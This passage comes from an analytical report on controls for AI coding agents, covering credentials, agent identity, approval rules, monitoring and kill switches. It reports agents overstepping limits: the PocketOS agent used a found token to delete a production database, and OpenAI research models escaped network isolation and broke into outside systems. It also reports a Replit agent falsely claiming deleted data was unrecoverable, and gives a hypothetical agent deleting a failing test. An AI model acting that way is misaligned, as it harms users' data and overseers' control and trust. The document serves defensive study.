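The most direct remedy is to keep credentials where an agent can't read them, as Stripe does with its isolated machines. Without the token, the agent would have had to stop or ask Crane. But isolation fails if the token is in the repository, because the agent gets a copy of the repository. The accounts differ slightly on where the token was. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyzes the case as an insurer might, describes the agent searching the codebase, while Abdelwahab places the token on the user's machine.

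A proxy can also hold the credentials, as it does for the model key in GitHub's workflows. This prevents the agent from leaking a token, but the agent can still use the proxy for harmful actions. Ganesan therefore proposes a separate program that keeps keys in secure hardware and signs a request only if it falls within limits a person has approved. The limits specify the allowed services and actions and an expiry date. Dangerous actions would require fresh approval, for instance on the person's phone. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, and it wouldn't have helped PocketOS while an old token was still in a file and Railway still accepted it.

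If the token could only have changed domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Crane complains that Railway's tokens were not limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process made it too easy to choose full access. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, the token had to work in production, and even a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete volumes there. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a discussion on Railway's forum after the incident, a customer was still asking for keys with a limited scope.

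Network allowlists, like the firewall in GitHub's workflows, would probably have helped less. If the agent needed Railway's API for its work on staging, the team would have had to allow that address, and requests to delete a production volume go to the same one. A rule based only on the address can't block those requests without also blocking the staging work. Allowlists are more useful against the theft of secrets, because the attacker has to send the secrets somewhere. They also help with packages if the team allows only its own registry of approved packages, though someone has to approve them.

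Crane could have undone the damage if deletion had been delayed, though the delay would not have stopped the agent. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted in its dashboard, but the older API endpoint that the agent called erased the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to backup deletion. This safeguard is unusually good because it works even if nobody predicted what the agent would do. However, somebody has to notice the deletion within two days, which was easy at PocketOS but might not be for a rarely used archive. The delay also doesn't protect data that an agent has changed or published.

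If PocketOS had kept backups under a separate account that the agent's token couldn't reach, Crane wouldn't have had to rely on Railway. PocketOS would have lost only the data since the last backup, perhaps a day's bookings. The same problem can occur with large hosting companies. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a developer describes learning from AWS that a deletion had also removed all of the database's snapshots.

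Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that the agent can't give itself, such as a reply to a text message. Approval fatigue should be less of a problem here because a company rarely deletes a production volume, and a message naming the database would stand out more than the fiftieth request to run a command.

The best pair of these safeguards for PocketOS would probably have been a token limited to domains and a separate backup. The limited token would have prevented this deletion, and the backup would have limited the damage from a mistake that nobody foresaw.

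### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane had paid for the most capable model and written safety rules for it. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, though Railway also changed its API and promised to make the choice of token clearer. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reports no answer from either.

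Others blame Crane. The essay *AI didn't delete your database, you did* argues that customers can't hold a tool responsible for their own mistakes, and one reader points out that old photos often have better backups. Crane acknowledges that Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he responds by asking whether a driver is at fault for a crash when the airbags they paid for don't exist.

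The comparison works for the token, since Crane had no warning that the token could delete a database. It works less well for the backups, because the documentation described the risk and another copy would have been cheap. The agent's conduct was the immediate cause, but Anthropic had publicly described similar behavior, and Replit's agent had deleted production data the year before. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* therefore treats the lack of an enforceable boundary as the decisive failure. Crane similarly concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the API and its tokens. On that basis, Railway bears the largest share of responsibility for the deletion itself, and PocketOS bears a substantial share for having no other backup.

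### Could a careless person have done the same?

*AI didn't delete your database, you did* also argues that if the agent had not called the endpoint, someone else eventually would have. The author once deleted a company's main code branch by editing the wrong command. A colleague restored it, and the author's next task was to automate the process.

The developer who lost the AWS database is a closer comparison, because a person approved an agent's command. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the developer describes using Claude to remove some cloud systems. The list of systems to delete had been replaced by the production list, and the developer hadn't noticed. Claude suggested deleting everything at once instead of one item at a time, and the developer agreed.

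A careless person can also destroy a database, and Railway's API would have carried out that person's request just as quickly. But both of these people made a mistake while doing a task they intended to do. A person at PocketOS could have done what the agent did, but only through several bad decisions in a row: responding to a mismatched credential by searching unrelated files for a token, using the token for something other than its purpose, and writing a deletion request by hand, all without asking a colleague.

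A careless person would also probably have used the dashboard, which Railway designed to make destructive actions hard to take by accident. A volume deleted there could still be restored for 48 hours. The agent used the API, which lacked this protection. A person who made the same mistake would therefore most likely have restored the volume.

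## One account, several actors: GitHub's approval rule and the IETF draft on agent identity

The agent at PocketOS used a token that Crane had created, and nothing in the token could show that an agent was sending the request. Letting an agent use a person's account is the quickest way to give it access, so many coding agents routinely work this way, without any misuse. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving agents personal credentials as a common pattern.

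### What fails when an agent borrows an account

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, gives the example of an agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The log shows an employee making a permitted export, and no field records that a machine did it unattended.

Sharing an account with an agent is bad for both the employer and the employee. Companies rely on non-repudiation, which means that people can't plausibly deny what they did. If Ana from the potion team shares her account, she can blame the agent for her own mistakes, but she also can't prove that the agent's mistakes weren't hers.

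The agent also gets all of Ana's access. It may need to edit only one folder, but her account can read customer data and deploy to production.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if an agent opens one through Ana's account, she can't approve it. But if the agent has a separate account, Ana can approve its pull request, and an ordinary check will pass because the two accounts are different. Giving an agent its own account therefore improves the log but weakens separation of duties, unless the system also records who started the agent. An agent with Ana's login could also approve a colleague's change, and the record would show a human review that never happened.

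### How GitHub attributes and approves Copilot's changes

GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, runs on GitHub's servers under its own name. Only people with write access to a repository can assign it tasks. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot is the author of each commit and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. Since March, each commit message has also linked to the session log.

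Without that link, an auditor could not tell one session from another. If Ana has five sessions running, all five commit as "Copilot." *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the same problem in identity standards, which have often failed to distinguish a program from one running instance of it.

Copilot's cloud agent has signed its commits since April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before then, teams couldn't use the agent in repositories that required signed commits. The signature is cryptographic evidence that the agent made the commit and nobody has altered it. GitHub labels such commits "Verified," which people may take to mean that someone has reviewed the code. Tenki, a software vendor, compares the signature to a notary's stamp, which confirms who signed a contract but not whether its terms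 are reasonable.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the pull request doesn't count. The principle goes back to at least July 2025, when the agent was in public preview and GitHub barred people from approving pull requests they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. GitHub's more recent pages differ on whether the requester is blocked from approving or can approve without it counting, but either way someone else has to approve the pull request.

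This closes the gap between Ana's account and the agent's, but it doesn't guarantee that two people read the code. When Ana writes a change and her colleague Ben approves it, both know what is in it. Ben's approval is also enough when Copilot writes the change, even if Ana has never read it. SLSA's highest source level effectively requires two readers for every change, and a team that wants the same would have to require two approvals on Copilot's pull requests. In a repository that requires no approvals, Ana can review and merge Copilot's change alone.

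Copilot can also start on a schedule or in response to an event, with nobody assigning the task. GitHub attributes this work to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve the resulting pull requests. This links every change to a person, but someone who set up an automation a year ago may no longer be paying attention to it.

A newer feature complicates the approval rule. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's separate review feature can give approvals that count toward the required number. Administrators must turn this on and can limit it to certain files. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it does a human reviewer's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot cloud agent.

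The September announcement does not specify whether Copilot may approve the cloud agent's own work. If so, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that Ana requested and Copilot both wrote and approved. A person still has to merge the cloud agent's pull requests, but that person could be Ana. Teams that want to keep separation of duties should leave Copilot approval off for the agent's changes, or require an additional approval from a person.

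### When Copilot's changes may start the pipeline

By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows." GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project because a workflow may have access to passwords and tokens. A pull request can also edit the workflow files. If workflows ran immediately, code that nobody had read could access those secrets.

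Requiring approval makes the agent wait to find out whether its code passes the tests. GitHub has let administrators remove this step since March (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). That seems reasonable if the workflows only run tests and hold no secrets, but much riskier if one of them can deploy to production. Keeping the step doesn't guarantee careful review. The person who approves can be the one who asked for the change, and someone with 20 open pull requests from Copilot may approve without reading.

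All these rules depend on GitHub identifying the work as Copilot's. If Ana runs a different agent on her laptop with her own Git credentials, its commits carry her name and the workflows start as they would for her own commits. So a team could have excellent records of its cloud agents' work but almost none of the work done by agents on its developers' machines.

### What the IETF draft proposes

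The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for any service to recognize an agent and the person it acts for. The six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity or security products. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted the draft after its third revision came out in July, and by September had replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The proposal is still a working document, and the details here come from the July version.

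The draft treats an agent as a workload, or a running piece of software, and combines standards that companies already use for other workloads, without adding new protocols. Each agent gets a unique identifier and a credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. Before issuing the credential, the platform can check what software is running and where. The credential expires after a short time, and the platform renews it automatically.

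Fixed API keys, by contrast, don't identify their user and usually last a long time. If a credential expires after ten minutes, an agent that later finds a copy in a file can't do what the agent at PocketOS did. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to credentials, much as GitHub's workflows keep the model key away from the agent.

The agent uses OAuth to act for Ana, so she doesn't have to share her password. She logs in and approves certain permissions, and an authorization server issues a token to the agent. If the agent later needs something riskier, the server can ask Ana to approve it on her phone. Under the draft, clicking "allow" in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the authorization server has to make the final decision.

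### A token with two names

Token exchange is the OAuth standard for trading one token for another. Darinor points out that it has been stable since January 2020, well before coding agents became common. It lets a token identify both the person who delegated the work, as the subject (`sub`), and the agent doing it, as the actor (`act`).

Suppose Ana asks a planning agent to fix the moon-phase calculation. The agent sends the authorization server its own credential together with a token showing that Ana has authorized it. The server checks both and issues a new token, which looks like this in simplified form:

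```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" },
  "aud": "code-host",
  "scope": "push to the moon-phase branch",
  "exp": "10:15"
}
```

The token works only for one branch at the code host, and it expires at 10:15. Ana can deploy to production, but the agent can't with this token. When the agent pushes a commit, the code host can log both Ana's name and the agent's. The company can also shut down the agent without locking Ana out of her account.

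The July draft also puts the person in `sub`, but it puts the agent in `client_id` and has no `act`. For a single agent, both formats carry the same information.

### When one agent starts another

Now suppose the planning agent starts a testing agent to write tests for the new calculation. The token exchange standard allows one actor to contain another, so the testing agent's token can record the whole chain:

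```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "testing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "code-host",
  "scope": "edit tests on the moon-phase branch",
  "exp": "10:12"
}
```

The outer actor is the agent working now, and the inner one is the agent that started it. With only `sub` and `client_id`, the token would name Ana and the testing agent but not the planning agent. Kasselman seems to accept that something is missing. In the chat log of a June meeting, published by the IETF (2026), he described the `act` field as one of the things that "may help fill a gap."

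Under the token exchange standard, a service decides whether to allow a request based on the person and the current agent. Earlier agents in the chain are recorded for information only. Ana may deploy, but she never gave the planning agent that permission. If the authorization server checks only what Ana may do, it could let the testing agent deploy. The server therefore has to make sure that each new token allows no more than the token of the agent that requested it.

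Say the testing agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing it. To find out how that happened, an auditor would need a record like this:

| Time | Event | Acting for | Agent | Started by | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Receives the task "fix the moon-phase calculation" | Ana | Planning agent | Ana | Push to one branch |
| 10:05 | Receives the task "add tests for flying potions" | Ana | Testing agent | Planning agent | Edit tests on that branch |
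| 10:09 | Deletes a failing test | Ana | Testing agent | Planning agent | Edit tests on that branch |

The record shows that neither Ana nor the planning agent asked for the deletion. If the record had no "started by" column, Ana might appear to have instructed the testing agent herself. Nobody could tell whose idea the deletion was without the text of the tasks.

The draft's minimum record includes the agent, the person, the resource, the requested action, whether the system allowed it, the time and an identifier that connects related events. It doesn't include the parent agent or the text of the task. The shared identifier would show that two agents' events belong together, but not which agent started the other. The draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain. For fleets with orchestrator agents, this should probably be a requirement.

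The same chain could extend GitHub's approval rule to any number of agents. If Ana starts one agent to write a change and another to review it, then approves it herself, the record contains three identities but only one person. An approval should count only if its chain starts with a different person than the change's chain does.

Detailed delegation records put privacy at risk. Flanagan warns that they can reveal what people were trying to achieve and under what constraints, and that outside services could connect one person's activities across different sites. A code host needs a record that Ana is behind a commit, but a public package registry doesn't. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sending each service only what it needs for its decision.

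### NIST's work so far

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Identity and authorization are a main focus. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST planned to extend existing security frameworks to agents and to examine whether agents need new ones.

The most concrete work is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In February, the project published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), with basic questions such as whether the information that identifies an agent should be permanent or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In late October, Booth and three colleagues published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026),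 which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. It plans to build demonstrations with commercial products, then publish a practice guide with example designs. The listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration project as planned, so companies now running agents have principles to follow but no tested design from NIST.

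### A third kind of identity?

Companies usually manage human identities and machine identities separately. A person logs in, approves actions and can answer for them afterward. A machine identity suits a script, because its owner knows what the script will do. An agent is software, but it acts with a person's authority and chooses its own steps, so some people want a third category of identity for it.

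Kasselman argues against inventing new protocols for AI. The minutes of the June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record his view that AI is software and that people tend to create AI protocols for problems that existing ones can solve. If every vendor designed its own kind of agent identity, the systems would probably not work together.

Some readers of NIST's August post disagreed in the comments. Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, argued that trusting an agent means trusting everything behind it, including the operator's servers, staff and key management. It said that when agents from several companies work together, each company has to rely on all the others and has no good way to verify them with current systems. Another reader objected that agents are probabilistic, and that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

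Some industry and government bodies support a middle position. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends extending existing systems to give agents distinct identities with their own lifecycle and accountability. NIST similarly wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them.

For coding agents inside one company, the middle position seems right, and GitHub's treatment of Copilot is an example of it. Copilot has its own name and signature, and GitHub records the person behind each task. Copilot needed a special approval rule because the usual one assumes that two accounts belong to two independent people, but the new rule works with ordinary accounts.

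Hushmesh's objection is stronger when agents cross company boundaries. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, covers platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent an identifier it never reuses and signs the agent's requests for access. Services set up trust in the platform only once, but they still have to trust it.

The objection about permissions is correct, but a third kind of identity wouldn't solve the problem. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how a task in ordinary language becomes a list of permissions. "Fix the moon-phase calculation" doesn't specify whether an agent may delete a test that gets in the way. The testing agent in the example had permission to edit tests, its token was valid and the record named everyone involved. Deleting the test was still a bad decision, and the deletion would reach the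 main codebase unless Ben noticed it in review or another check caught it.

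## Rules added after agents were at work: KubeStellar, Replit, Amazon and OpenAI

While the Copilot agent was still in public preview, GitHub stopped people from approving pull requests they had asked it to make. Many organizations add such rules only after their agents have been working for weeks or months and something has gone wrong. KubeStellar, a small open-source project, and Replit, a platform for building apps, both did this. Newspapers reported that Amazon did too, which Amazon disputes. OpenAI added controls in 2026 after its models twice got around limits on their internet access. A team loses little by starting without controls if they work just as well when added late.

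### KubeStellar: tests after two weeks of agent code

KubeStellar Console is a dashboard for managing groups of servers. Its maintainer started it from scratch in mid-December 2025, working alone with two coding agents in parallel. The maintainer later described the experience on the blog of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project.

For two weeks, the agents did in two hours what the maintainer would have expected to take three days. Then builds began to break for reasons that were hard to trace. The agents overwrote design decisions from the day before and edited files nobody had mentioned. Fixing one thing could break three others, and the maintainer was soon spending more time undoing changes than reviewing them.

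The agents wrote code faster than the maintainer could read it, and the project apparently had few automatic checks to make up for that. The number of agents was probably not the problem, since most of the Microsoft employees who ran parallel sessions followed two to four at once.

The maintainer first wrote down the corrections that kept coming up. One guide listed the most common reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests and covered about 90% of the maintainer's criteria. The mistakes stopped recurring, but nothing makes an agent obey such a file, as Columbia DAPLab (2026), a university research group, points out. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* therefore recommends putting rules in the CI system, arguing that one check there catches more bugs than a thousand lines of instructions.

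The maintainer then added 32 nightly test suites over four weeks, and the share of code that the tests run rose to 91%. A drag-and-drop test passed only about 85% of the time on working code. Requiring it for merging would block about 15% of good changes at random. Allowing one retry would reduce that to about 2%, but would also let more bad changes through. A change that breaks the feature half the time would pass a single run about 43% of the time, and at least one of two runs about 67% of the time. The maintainer spent three days on this test and traced the problem to the timing of an animation.

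The maintainer automated more of the work only after that. The system now records how many pull requests the project accepts in each category and assigns agents more work in the categories where they do well. The agents stopped working on a category called "operator" because the project had merged 11 of its pull requests and closed 129 without merging them.

Over 82 days, the project accepted about 81% of pull requests. The maintainer gives no acceptance rate from before the checks, which weakens this figure as evidence that they helped. Dropping a category with a low acceptance rate also raises the average without improving any code. Suppose the agents opened 1,000 pull requests, including the 140 in the operator category, and the project accepted 81% of the others. The overall rate would be about 71%, so leaving out that category would raise it by ten percentage points.

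The maintainer credits the checks rather than better models, although new models came out during those months. The clearest evidence is that the maintainer was ready to scrap the approach in its first weeks, but four months later the same kind of agents were doing useful work on the project every day. So one person can add effective checks late, at least to a project with only a few weeks of code to test. A company with two years of untested agent code would have much more work to do, and the maintainer doesn't know whether the method works on projects with more than one maintainer.

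### Replit: two databases instead of one

Replit's customers build and host apps by describing to an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was posting publicly about building an app this way. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. The agent claimed the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back.

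The agent had been able to reach live data while developing the app. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had started automatically giving apps separate development and production databases. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan but not carry it out.

Lemkin's order to change nothing was only text, whereas a separate database limits the damage whatever the agent does. That is a good reason to expect the new rule to work, but it is based on the design rather than on a count of accidents prevented.

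Separate databases protect live data only if the agent has no credentials for production. Nine months later, PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent reached the production database with a token it had found. Changes also have to reach production eventually, so if an agent writes a faulty script to change a database's structure and a developer publishes it without a proper test, the script can still delete live data.

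Replit also separated the databases too late to protect Lemkin's records, which only an existing backup could restore. Replit could fix the cause within days because it ran the platform and could change the default for its customers. A company whose developers each set up their own databases would have to find and separate them one by one.

### Amazon: an approval rule that the company denies

In early March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what followed and how Amazon disputes it.

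Five days after the six-hour outage, Amazon's retail technology staff met to discuss the incidents. According to the Financial Times, a document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, conceded that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site.

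The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Amazon started requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon already had code reviews, but a separate requirement for AI-assisted work would have been new.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and describes the meeting as a routine weekly review. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

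Treadwell's "controlled friction" could apply to every change in critical areas, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon could then truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. But the reported rule for junior and mid-level engineers contradicts Amazon's statement, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

If Amazon's explanation of the incident is correct, the reported rule might not have prevented it. An engineer who reads an agent's advice and then makes the change by hand may not label it AI-assisted, so the rule might not apply. Even if it did, the senior engineer would have to know the wiki was out of date to catch the mistake. Correcting or removing outdated pages would deal with the cause more directly and help people as well as agents.

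The rule would also take up much of a senior engineer's day. Suppose a senior engineer works with six junior colleagues, each of whom submits three AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take four and a half hours a day. The senior engineer would have to read faster, let changes wait or give up most other work. Restricting the rule to critical areas, as Treadwell's note suggests, would be much easier to sustain.

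Amazon could announce a rule like this within days because it already had a review process to add it to. No one has published outage counts from before and after the rule, so the case provides almost no evidence on whether extra approval makes AI-assisted changes safer.

### OpenAI: controls after July that failed in September

OpenAI's problem was with research models, most of them still in training or testing, rather than coding agents that propose changes to a product. But like coding agents, these models run code and use tools, and OpenAI had to add controls to a large research operation that was already running.

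In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each job before letting it resume.

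OpenAI had been monitoring the jobs it considered riskiest, but not every job in which a model used tools. It expanded the monitoring, strengthened the isolation of its research machines and paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI says these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing as the model use it covers. A significant number of jobs that used its most capable models were still on hold when OpenAI published this account on August 18.

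In September, a model in training again got past its restrictions, this time by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It then contacted an outside chatbot. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

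The response afterward was much slower. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the job was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether to stop it. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's August procedure already required staff to pause the job if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was one of these, OpenAI had the right rule but no reliable way to carry it out.

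OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed with the models offline. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now cuts whole research clusters off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so staff can find gaps before a model in training does.

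OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, the company says it also wants written safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, though it is still working toward a full, rigorous safety case.

### How the 35-second stop works

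On November 9, seven weeks after the September pause began, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number when a researcher starts it. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model, and the software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks its number as terminated, and the software then refuses all of the job's further requests.

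The software stores recent permissions briefly because checking every request from scratch would be too slow. A stopped job may therefore continue for up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

OpenAI put the stop in the model software because research code is spread across many teams and changes constantly. Adding a stop to each program would have taken far longer, and somebody would probably have missed a few. Every program needs output from a model, so one check there covers them all. When agents are already at work, a new control is generally easiest to add at a point they all have to pass through.

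Control Room shortens the technical part of the delay, but its 35 seconds start only after a person or monitor has decided to stop the job. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, and a reviewer started three minutes later. If Control Room had existed then and the reviewer had decided immediately, the job would have stopped within about 19 minutes of the breach.

Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the program may keep running without further output from the model. A command the agent has already sent can therefore finish. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so a 35-second stop would have come too late even if someone had reacted instantly.

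OpenAI has some evidence that its additions help. When it replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring in place, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the engineers who built the monitoring knew about the July incident, so this was an easier test than a new kind of escape. September was a better test. The added isolation failed to prevent a breach, but the added monitoring caught it.

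There are no published figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Outside assessments may provide better evidence. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, would begin assessing its safeguards and monitoring.

### Do the controls have to come first?

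In *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery* (2026), software engineering researcher Francis Kagai argues that, since nobody can review an agent's steps in advance, organizations should set limits outside the agent that hold whatever it decides. Kagai expects organizations without such limits to learn which ones they needed from accidents in production.

Kagai's main example is an agent that releases a new version of a payment service during a busy sale. The agent first proposes a plan, and a separate program approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. The limits might require that at least 99.5% of payments succeed and that a person approve the release before more than 5% of customers get the new version. During the release, another program monitors the results and pauses the rollout if the success rate falls too low.

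Kagai also wants operators of financial systems to be able to stop an agent in less than a second. The example suggests that limiting the number of customers affected matters more than stopping the agent quickly. If the service handles 2,000 payments a minute, about 1,170 go through in 35 seconds. If only 2% of customers have the new version, a fault reaches about 23 of those payments before a 35-second stop takes effect. The paper is a proposal without data, so it can't show that teams with these limits have fewer accidents.

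Companies that sell controls make a similar argument. Rob Whiteley is chief executive of Coder, which sells managed workspaces for developers and agents. In TechRadar's July article *Why AI coding agents keep stalling before production*, Whiteley said that 61% of 100 engineering organizations already run agents but almost none trust them in production. Whiteley blames missing governance and recommends running each task in an isolated workspace that can reach only listed network addresses, giving the agent only the permissions the task needs, and having a person decide what ships.

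This advice is sensible, but the survey doesn't establish why companies keep agents out of production. The reason may be that agents make mistakes, which Whiteley also mentions, and better access controls would solve only part of that problem. The 61% also means most of these companies can no longer put the controls first. Many of Coder's potential customers need to add controls late, and its marketing suggests they can. Coder's *Deploying AI Agents at Scale Without Sacrificing Control & Governance* (2026) describes adding its firewall for agents as a one-line change to a workspace template. That is easy only for companies whose agents already work in Coder's workspaces. Companies with agents on hundreds of laptops would have to move them first.

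Teleport, which sells identity systems, uses "retrofitting" to mean fitting agents into identity systems built for people and machines. Its chief executive argues in TechRadar's *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production* that this work takes up engineers' time and stalls projects. The objection is to old identity systems, not to adding rules late. Teleport's product, one identity system for people, machines and agents, is itself something most companies would add after their agents had started work.

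OpenAI's experience supports the claim that controls added late disrupt work. It paused some work for two weeks in the summer and its most capable models for another 11 days in the fall, and some jobs waited longer. But building isolation earlier would also have taken engineering time, so adding it late accounts for only part of the disruption.

Late rules also have an advantage, because a team that has watched its agents work knows better what to forbid. KubeStellar's maintainer based the project's list of reasons for rejecting pull requests on actual rejections. A list written before the agents started would probably have left out many of their habits and included problems that never came up.

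### Is the ordinary pipeline enough?

In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a product executive at Gearset, which sells tools for releasing software, argues that agents need few special rules and that their changes should go through the same pipeline as everyone else's. Experienced engineers can also write bad code, so teams already need tests, reviews and approvals. The executive recognizes that a team whose output rises from ten changes to 40 may only have moved its backlog to review, and therefore wants automatic checks to handle more of the reviewing.

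This fits KubeStellar well, because the damage there was in the code and stricter tests in the pipeline caught much of it. But Replit's agent deleted a live database directly, and OpenAI's models reached the internet while they were running. Neither action was a proposed code change, so no code review or merge check could have blocked it. At Amazon, if the company's account is right, the trouble started with advice to an engineer. Agents' code needs a good pipeline, but other controls have to limit what an agent can do before it submits any code.

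These limits on network access and credentials don't depend on each developer being careful every time. They therefore also work for developers who, as Fortune (2026) observes, let agents decide more for themselves, partly to save time.

### Widening autonomy in stages

Many teams prefer to start agents on narrow tasks and give them more freedom as they prove reliable. GitLab's *Guiding Principles* calls this approach "Crawl-Walk-Run" and recommends it for the company's own use of AI. GitLab also sets autonomy levels for each repository, since some are better prepared for agents than others. The Gearset executive compares an agent to a new colleague, whose work the team reviews closely at first.

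Kagai's levels show what a stage can mean in practice:

| Level | What the system may decide | Releasing the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Follows the same steps whatever the traffic |
| 1 | Set responses to known failures | Restarts a trial version that has crashed |
| 2 | A plan, which a person must approve | Suggests starting with 2% of traffic |
| 3 | Its own actions within fixed limits | Starts with 2% and pauses if payments fail |
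| 4 | A strategy across several services | Coordinates payment, settlement and notification releases |

A company can use different levels for different kinds of change. Kagai suggests level 3 for routine releases of a payment system and level 2 for changes to the structure of its database. Before moving up a level, the company should check that its monitoring detects violations, that people respond quickly enough and that rollback works under production conditions.

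Kagai also adapts the error budget, the amount of failure a service may have before its team must act. If at least 99.5% of a million payments a month must succeed, the budget is 5,000 failures. An agent whose releases have caused 4,000 failed payments has little budget left, so a person would soon have to approve its actions again. Unlike a simple series of promotions, this gives the company a reason to reduce an agent's autonomy as well as increase it.

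Staged autonomy works best for frequent tasks, because a team gets evidence quickly. KubeStellar had 140 results when it stopped giving agents operator work, more than enough to see that they were bad at it. Rare tasks take much longer to assess. A team needs 60 successes without a failure to support a failure rate below 5%, which takes 20 months if it changes its database structure three times a month. It will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and results from an old model are weaker evidence about a new one. Dangerous operations are often rare too, so the team may need to keep approving them for years.

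The team should base these decisions on rollbacks and defects that reach users, since a high approval rate may only reflect tired reviewers.

### What a team can add late

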